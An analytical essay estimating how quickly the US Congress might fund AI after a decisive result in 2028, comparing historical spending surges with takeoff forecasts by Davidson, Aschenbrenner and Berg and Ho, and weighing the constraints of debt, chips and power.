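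The premise that a decisive AI result would resemble the historical shocks is even weaker. Three of those shocks were attacks, and Sputnik was a rival's success. High returns to AI would be an opportunity, which companies can pursue without a vote in Congress. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest technology firms would spend $700 billion on AI in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and other estimates that they would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. If a result in 2028 made AI look far more profitable, these firms would probably be the first to spend more. Congress might then see less need for public money, or care more about taxing the profits and helping people who had lost their jobs.

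A Chinese breakthrough would be more like Sputnik. The nearest example so far, DeepSeek's R1, brought little public money. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on an economics blog, contrasts the tripling of the National Science Foundation's budget after Sputnik with President Trump's proposals to cut that agency by 56 percent and the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 percent. The contrast is a little unfair, because the post credits Sputnik with all of NASA's growth, most of which followed the 1961 decision to go to the Moon, and because R1 only came close to the best American models. A Chinese system that was clearly ahead might alarm Congress much more than R1 did.

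If an AI system did serious harm, such as causing a long blackout, the situation would be closer to September 2001. Congress would probably approve money within weeks, but much of it might go to repairs and defenses rather than to more powerful AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects officials to treat advanced AI as a weapon even if companies build it as a product. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that no government would leave a technology of such military importance to startups. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about AI's power and military value but denies that a government takeover follows, citing industries such as electricity, aerospace and the internet. A commenter on the post replied that AI is more like nuclear weapons, because it depends on something scarce that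 a government can monitor, as the bomb depended on enriched uranium. Even if that is right, it supports public control better than public spending, because a government could license or guard large computing clusters that private investors had paid for.

### What forecasters assume about spending

Forecasts of AI progress often include an assumption about how quickly money will arrive. The table below compares four of them: Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023); *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision of Davidson's model by another author; Aschenbrenner's chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*; and an estimate for the research group Epoch AI by Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

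| Forecast | Who pays | How much | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Companies and governments together | AI computing grows about 25% a year, up to 10% of world output | After "wake-up" |
| *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* | Mainly companies | Spending on training grows about 2.5-fold a year, then more slowly | Wake-up by the end of 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner | Companies first, then Congress | World investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027 and about $8 trillion by 2030 | Government project by 2027 or 2028 |
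| Berg and Ho | A US government project that pools private computing | 0.8% of US GDP, or $244 billion a year | For three years, to the end of 2027 |

In Davidson's model, "wake-up" is when technology companies, governments and militaries realize that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. This happens in the model when AI can automate about 6 percent of cognitive work. Davidson thought impressive demonstrations would probably trigger it while AI was still producing far less value than that. After wake-up, spending depends on how fast factories can make chips, because buyers will pay almost anything for them.

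Davidson estimated that speed from a few loosely comparable cases. They included wartime munitions production, which mostly grew at rates of 20 to 45 percent a year in the Second World War, and chip factories, which take two to five years to build. He chose 22 percent for AI computing. Because this rate compounds continuously, it equals about 25 percent from one year to the next:

e^0.22 = 1.25

He described these estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

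The model does not separate public from private money, so it can't predict when Congress would vote to fund AI. Events since 2023 suggest that public and private spending don't rise together. The largest technology firms were on course to double their AI spending in 2026, much faster than Davidson's 25 percent, so by this standard they had already woken up. Congress had not, since it appropriated none of the Pentagon's large AI request. (Spending in dollars can grow faster than Davidson's rate because the model ignores how rising demand affects chip prices.)

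*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* predicted that most of society would wake up to advanced AI during 2026. In its central scenario, AI can automate the whole economy by late 2028, and in its conservative one, by 2035. The author assumed that growth in computing would slow from 2025. Otherwise, leading companies would each have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, and the author thought this unlikely unless AI was visibly close to human abilities. Amazon alone planned about $200 billion in capital spending for 2026, though not all of it for AI.

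Aschenbrenner also underestimated private money, at least in the short run. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, less than the $700 billion estimated for the largest firms alone. His forecast for government has fared worse so far. He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and that Congress would then appropriate "trillions for chips and power". By December 2026 Congress had not done so, though the forecast could still come true. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, Dubach likewise finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

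The precedent he relies on most is the pandemic, when Congress went from little concern to spending more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks. This is good evidence that Congress can vote quickly, but much weaker evidence that a government can build quickly. His other precedent, the atomic bomb, was slow to start. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. Measuring the lag from the recognized shock leaves out the years a government may take to recognize a decisive technology.

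Berg and Ho calculated that if the government spent as large a share of GDP on AI as it did on NASA at the agency's peak, $244 billion a year, then three years of spending could pay for a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A separate estimate, based on Nvidia's sales, gave 3 × 10²⁹. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

They assumed ample political support, so their project gets its full budget from the first year. NASA did not. Its outlays in the three fiscal years after Gagarin's flight were 21, 43 and 70 percent of their later peak. Berg and Ho also assumed that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year. The two schedules then compare as follows:

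Full budget from the start: 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99

NASA's pace: 0.21 + (0.43 × 1.3) + (0.70 × 1.69) = 1.95

At NASA's pace, the project would have about half as much computing power for its training run. That would put it only about six months behind, because the computing power used to train leading models has been growing four- or fivefold a year.

The largest technology firms' spending has also reached $700 billion a year, almost three times what Berg and Ho assumed for their project. The government could add to this by consolidating computing. Berg and Ho estimated that putting the country's AI computing under one organization would multiply the largest project's computing by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year, even without new chips or power plants.

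Other recent work gives public money a smaller role. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) forecasts that investment will keep growing exponentially until 2030. Its list of the most likely causes of a change in that trend includes investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, but not a surge of public money. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, calculates how much to invest rather than assuming a fixed path, and its adjustment costs make a sudden increase expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a fully state-run project very unlikely because of its cost, legal challenges and the government's limited capacity. It proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, with the allies paying part of the cost.

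### Three courses from 1 January 2028

The dates below assume that a decisive result comes on 1 January 2028 and that public money then follows one of the historical courses. Each date adds a historical lag, in whole months, to that day. The space program appears twice because its lag can be counted from Sputnik or from Gagarin's flight.

| Course | First new money | Peak appropriations | Peak outlays |
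|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | April 2028 | May 2029 | End of 2030 |
| Apollo, from Gagarin's flight | May 2028 | June 2031 | April 2033 |
| Apollo, from Sputnik | Requested in April 2028 | December 2034 | October 2036 |
| After September 2001 | 8 January 2028 | January 2037 (January 2035 in constant dollars) | January 2038 |

The actual dates would depend on the fiscal calendar. The largest appropriation of the Korean War came in a regular annual law. The regular laws closest to May 2029 are due in October 2028 and October 2029, so a peak between them would require a large supplemental appropriation. Because a new president will take office in January 2029, one president would send the first emergency requests and the next would sign the largest appropriation if funding followed the Korean timeline.

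To compare the size of the courses, we can apply the historical rises in spending, as shares of GDP, to the GDP of about $33.3 trillion implied by the Senate's 2027 defense bill:

Korea: 9% × 33.3 = $3.0 trillion a year

Apollo: 0.8% × 33.3 = $0.27 trillion a year

After September 2001: 1.8% × 33.3 = $0.60 trillion a year

These are the rises at the peak. The accounts also show how much of the eventual rise in outlays had happened by each earlier year. In Korea, for example, outlays were $11.7 billion before the war, $19.6 billion in its first fiscal year and $43.4 billion at the peak:

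(19.6 − 11.7) ÷ (43.4 − 11.7) = 25%

Applying the same method to each surge gives the extra spending in the first three fiscal years:

| Course | First year | Second year | Third year | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 750 | 2,550 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Apollo, from Gagarin's flight | 27 | 93 | 176 | 266 |
| After September 2001 | 66 | 150 | 228 | 600 |

(Billions of dollars a year above the level before the shock, at a GDP of $33.3 trillion.)

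The Korean figures are probably too high for the first year of an AI program. Much of the early money in 1950 and 1951 went to soldiers' pay and other running costs, and an AI program would have few such costs. Outlays on weapons, research and construction had risen by only 12 percent of their eventual increase in the first year of the war and 66 percent in the second. At that pace, extra spending on AI in the first year would be about $360 billion instead of $750 billion.

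Even that is a large sum, about half of what the biggest technology firms were spending on AI in 2026. On the other two courses, the government's extra spending in the first year would be less than a tenth of what those firms were spending. Unless the response were on the scale of a major war, companies would still provide most of the money for AI in 2028.

### If AI speeds up over months or over years

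Whether these courses are fast enough depends on how quickly AI improves after the decisive result. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and would be clearly superhuman within another year. On that timeline, if the result on 1 January 2028 is a system that can do 20 percent of jobs, AI could do all of them by about January 2031 and would be superhuman by about January 2032.

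If AI funding followed the Korean course, appropriations would peak 20 months before AI could do every job, and outlays would peak at about the time it could. If funding followed the Apollo course, counting from Gagarin's flight, appropriations would peak five months after AI could do every job, and outlays 27 months after. On the remaining courses, every peak would come more than three years after AI could do every job.

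The central scenario in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* leaves less time, with about two years between society's wake-up and full automation. In this example, those two years would end around January 2030. Congress could have voted a Korea-sized sum by then, but agencies would have paid out much less than the peak amount. In that scenario, AI improves more in the two years around full automation than in the previous decade, and about three-quarters of that improvement comes in the year afterwards.

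Aschenbrenner expects the most important changes to happen within about a year. If he is right, it hardly matters when spending peaks, because a government would depend on computing that already existed and on whatever money Congress approved in the first weeks. As in September 2001, agencies might be able to use only a small part of that money at once.

The slower courses would matter more if progress took a decade, or if AI became capable quickly but industry adopted it slowly. Davidson distinguishes growth in AI's abilities from growth in its effects, which regulation and scarce equipment could delay. Public spending that peaked in 2031 could still fund power plants, factories or defenses that countries needed for years afterwards.

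### Spending before Congress votes

A government could also act before any new appropriation, most simply by renting computing from companies that already have it. In 1961 NASA had to wait for contractors to design its rockets, but in 2028 an agency could run its work in existing data centers as soon as it had a contract and enough security.

The agency would still need money to pay the rent. Yearly defense appropriations usually let the Pentagon move several billion dollars between accounts for urgent, unforeseen needs, but not to items that Congress has refused to fund. That would cover only a small part of the $46.0 billion the department wanted for AI computing in FY2027. If Congress explicitly rejected that program, the Pentagon might not be allowed to transfer money to it at all.

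Agencies can also redirect money within their own programs. By July 2026 their commitments to the Genesis Mission covered 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the administration expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. At least some of the Genesis money therefore probably came from existing budgets. Redirecting money is quick, but each dollar has to come from other work, so it can't produce a surge as large as the historical ones.

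The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others. Berg and Ho report that the government invoked it more than 100 times during the pandemic, and they suggest using it to give an AI project priority for power generation equipment. This could save months when every supplier has a waiting list. But an agency still has to pay for what it orders, and most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

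The act also lets the government pay companies to expand production, but this requires an appropriation. The Department of War requested $23.6 billion for such payments in FY2027. The request included advanced packaging, the step that joins chips to their memory, which Aschenbrenner identified as one of the main bottlenecks for AI chips. Missiles, metals, batteries and several other industries would share the money.

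The largest sum on paper is the $200 billion of lending authority that Congress gave the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital in the reconciliation act of July 2025. That is three-quarters of a peak year on the Apollo course. But lending also needs an appropriation, called a credit subsidy, to cover what the government expects a loan to cost it over its lifetime. The department asked for $20 billion of subsidy to use with the $200 billion:

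20 ÷ 200 = 10%

At that rate, each dollar of subsidy supports ten dollars of loans, so Congress can finance a lot of lending with a fairly small appropriation. Without a new appropriation, the office can lend only as much as its existing subsidy allows. Loans also work better for projects that earn money. A company could repay a loan for a data center or a chip factory from its sales, but secret military research or work on AI safety might never earn anything.

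Presidents can reorganize the government much faster than they can fund it. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Such a body could speed up the response to a later shock, because someone would already be responsible for making plans. NSC-68 helped in this way in 1950. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* recommends similar preparation, including draft legislation and plans for structuring a government AI project.

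### What could delay the money

AI may never produce an event that everyone recognizes as decisive. If its abilities grow a little with each new model, officials can disagree for years about whether the decisive moment has come, as they did about the Soviet threat before June 1950. Without a shock, even a president's favorite program can struggle to get funding. In November 2026, Senate appropriators cut Trump's $17 billion request for the Golden Dome missile defense system and said that relying on reconciliation threatened the program's success (Lawrence 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

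Supporters of a national AI project also disagree about its purpose. In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI before China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) puts more weight on protecting American laboratories from Chinese espionage, and the Genesis Mission aims at scientific discovery. These goals call for very different budgets, since guarding a few companies' research might cost a small fraction of what it would cost to build the world's largest computing cluster.

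Public debt is a bigger obstacle than it was in 1950, when the budget was close to balance. Federal debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026, after growing by $3 trillion in a year, according to Axios' *America's capital crunch* (2026). If the government borrowed for an AI program as large as the Korean War buildup, its debt would grow about twice as fast. Frederick Kempe of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues that debt at this level leaves less room to respond to a crisis. He notes that interest payments overtook defense spending in 2024. Defense had cost about twice as much as interest on average over the previous half century.

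A decisive AI result might itself make borrowing more expensive. Wachter and Wachter (2026) model an AI boom that investors expect to raise long-run growth to about 7 percent a year, with a large risk that it won't. In their model the interest rate on safe debt rises by about half a percentage point. The public held about $31.3 trillion of federal debt in March 2026, so once the government had refinanced all of it, the extra interest would be:

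31.3 × 0.5% = $0.16 trillion a year

That is more than half the peak cost of an Apollo-sized program. Growth of 7 percent would bring in far more tax revenue than that, but the government would have to borrow before it knew whether the boom would come. Debt would probably restrain a response to an opportunity more than a response to an attack, though it did not stop Congress from borrowing trillions in 2020.

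The supply of chips and electricity would also limit spending. If total AI investment reached $1 trillion in 2027 and could then grow only 25 percent a year, it would be about $2 trillion in 2030. A government on the Korean course would by then be trying to spend $3 trillion a year. Aschenbrenner thought faster growth was possible, but by his own estimates it would be very hard. He calculated that $2 trillion of investment in 2028 would take about a fifth of American electricity and AI chips equal to all of the most advanced production in 2024 at TSMC, the leading chipmaker.

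Forecasters disagree about whether power or chips would run short first. Aschenbrenner considered power the tighter limit, though he thought the country could add enough with natural gas plants, which take about two years to build. Berg and Ho expected chips to run short first. They calculated that their training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that companies already planned to install in 2027.

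Either shortage would weaken the effect of a late surge in public money, because companies would already be buying most of what suppliers could produce. A government that outbid them would get a larger share of the country's AI computing, but the total would grow only as fast as factories and power plants allowed.
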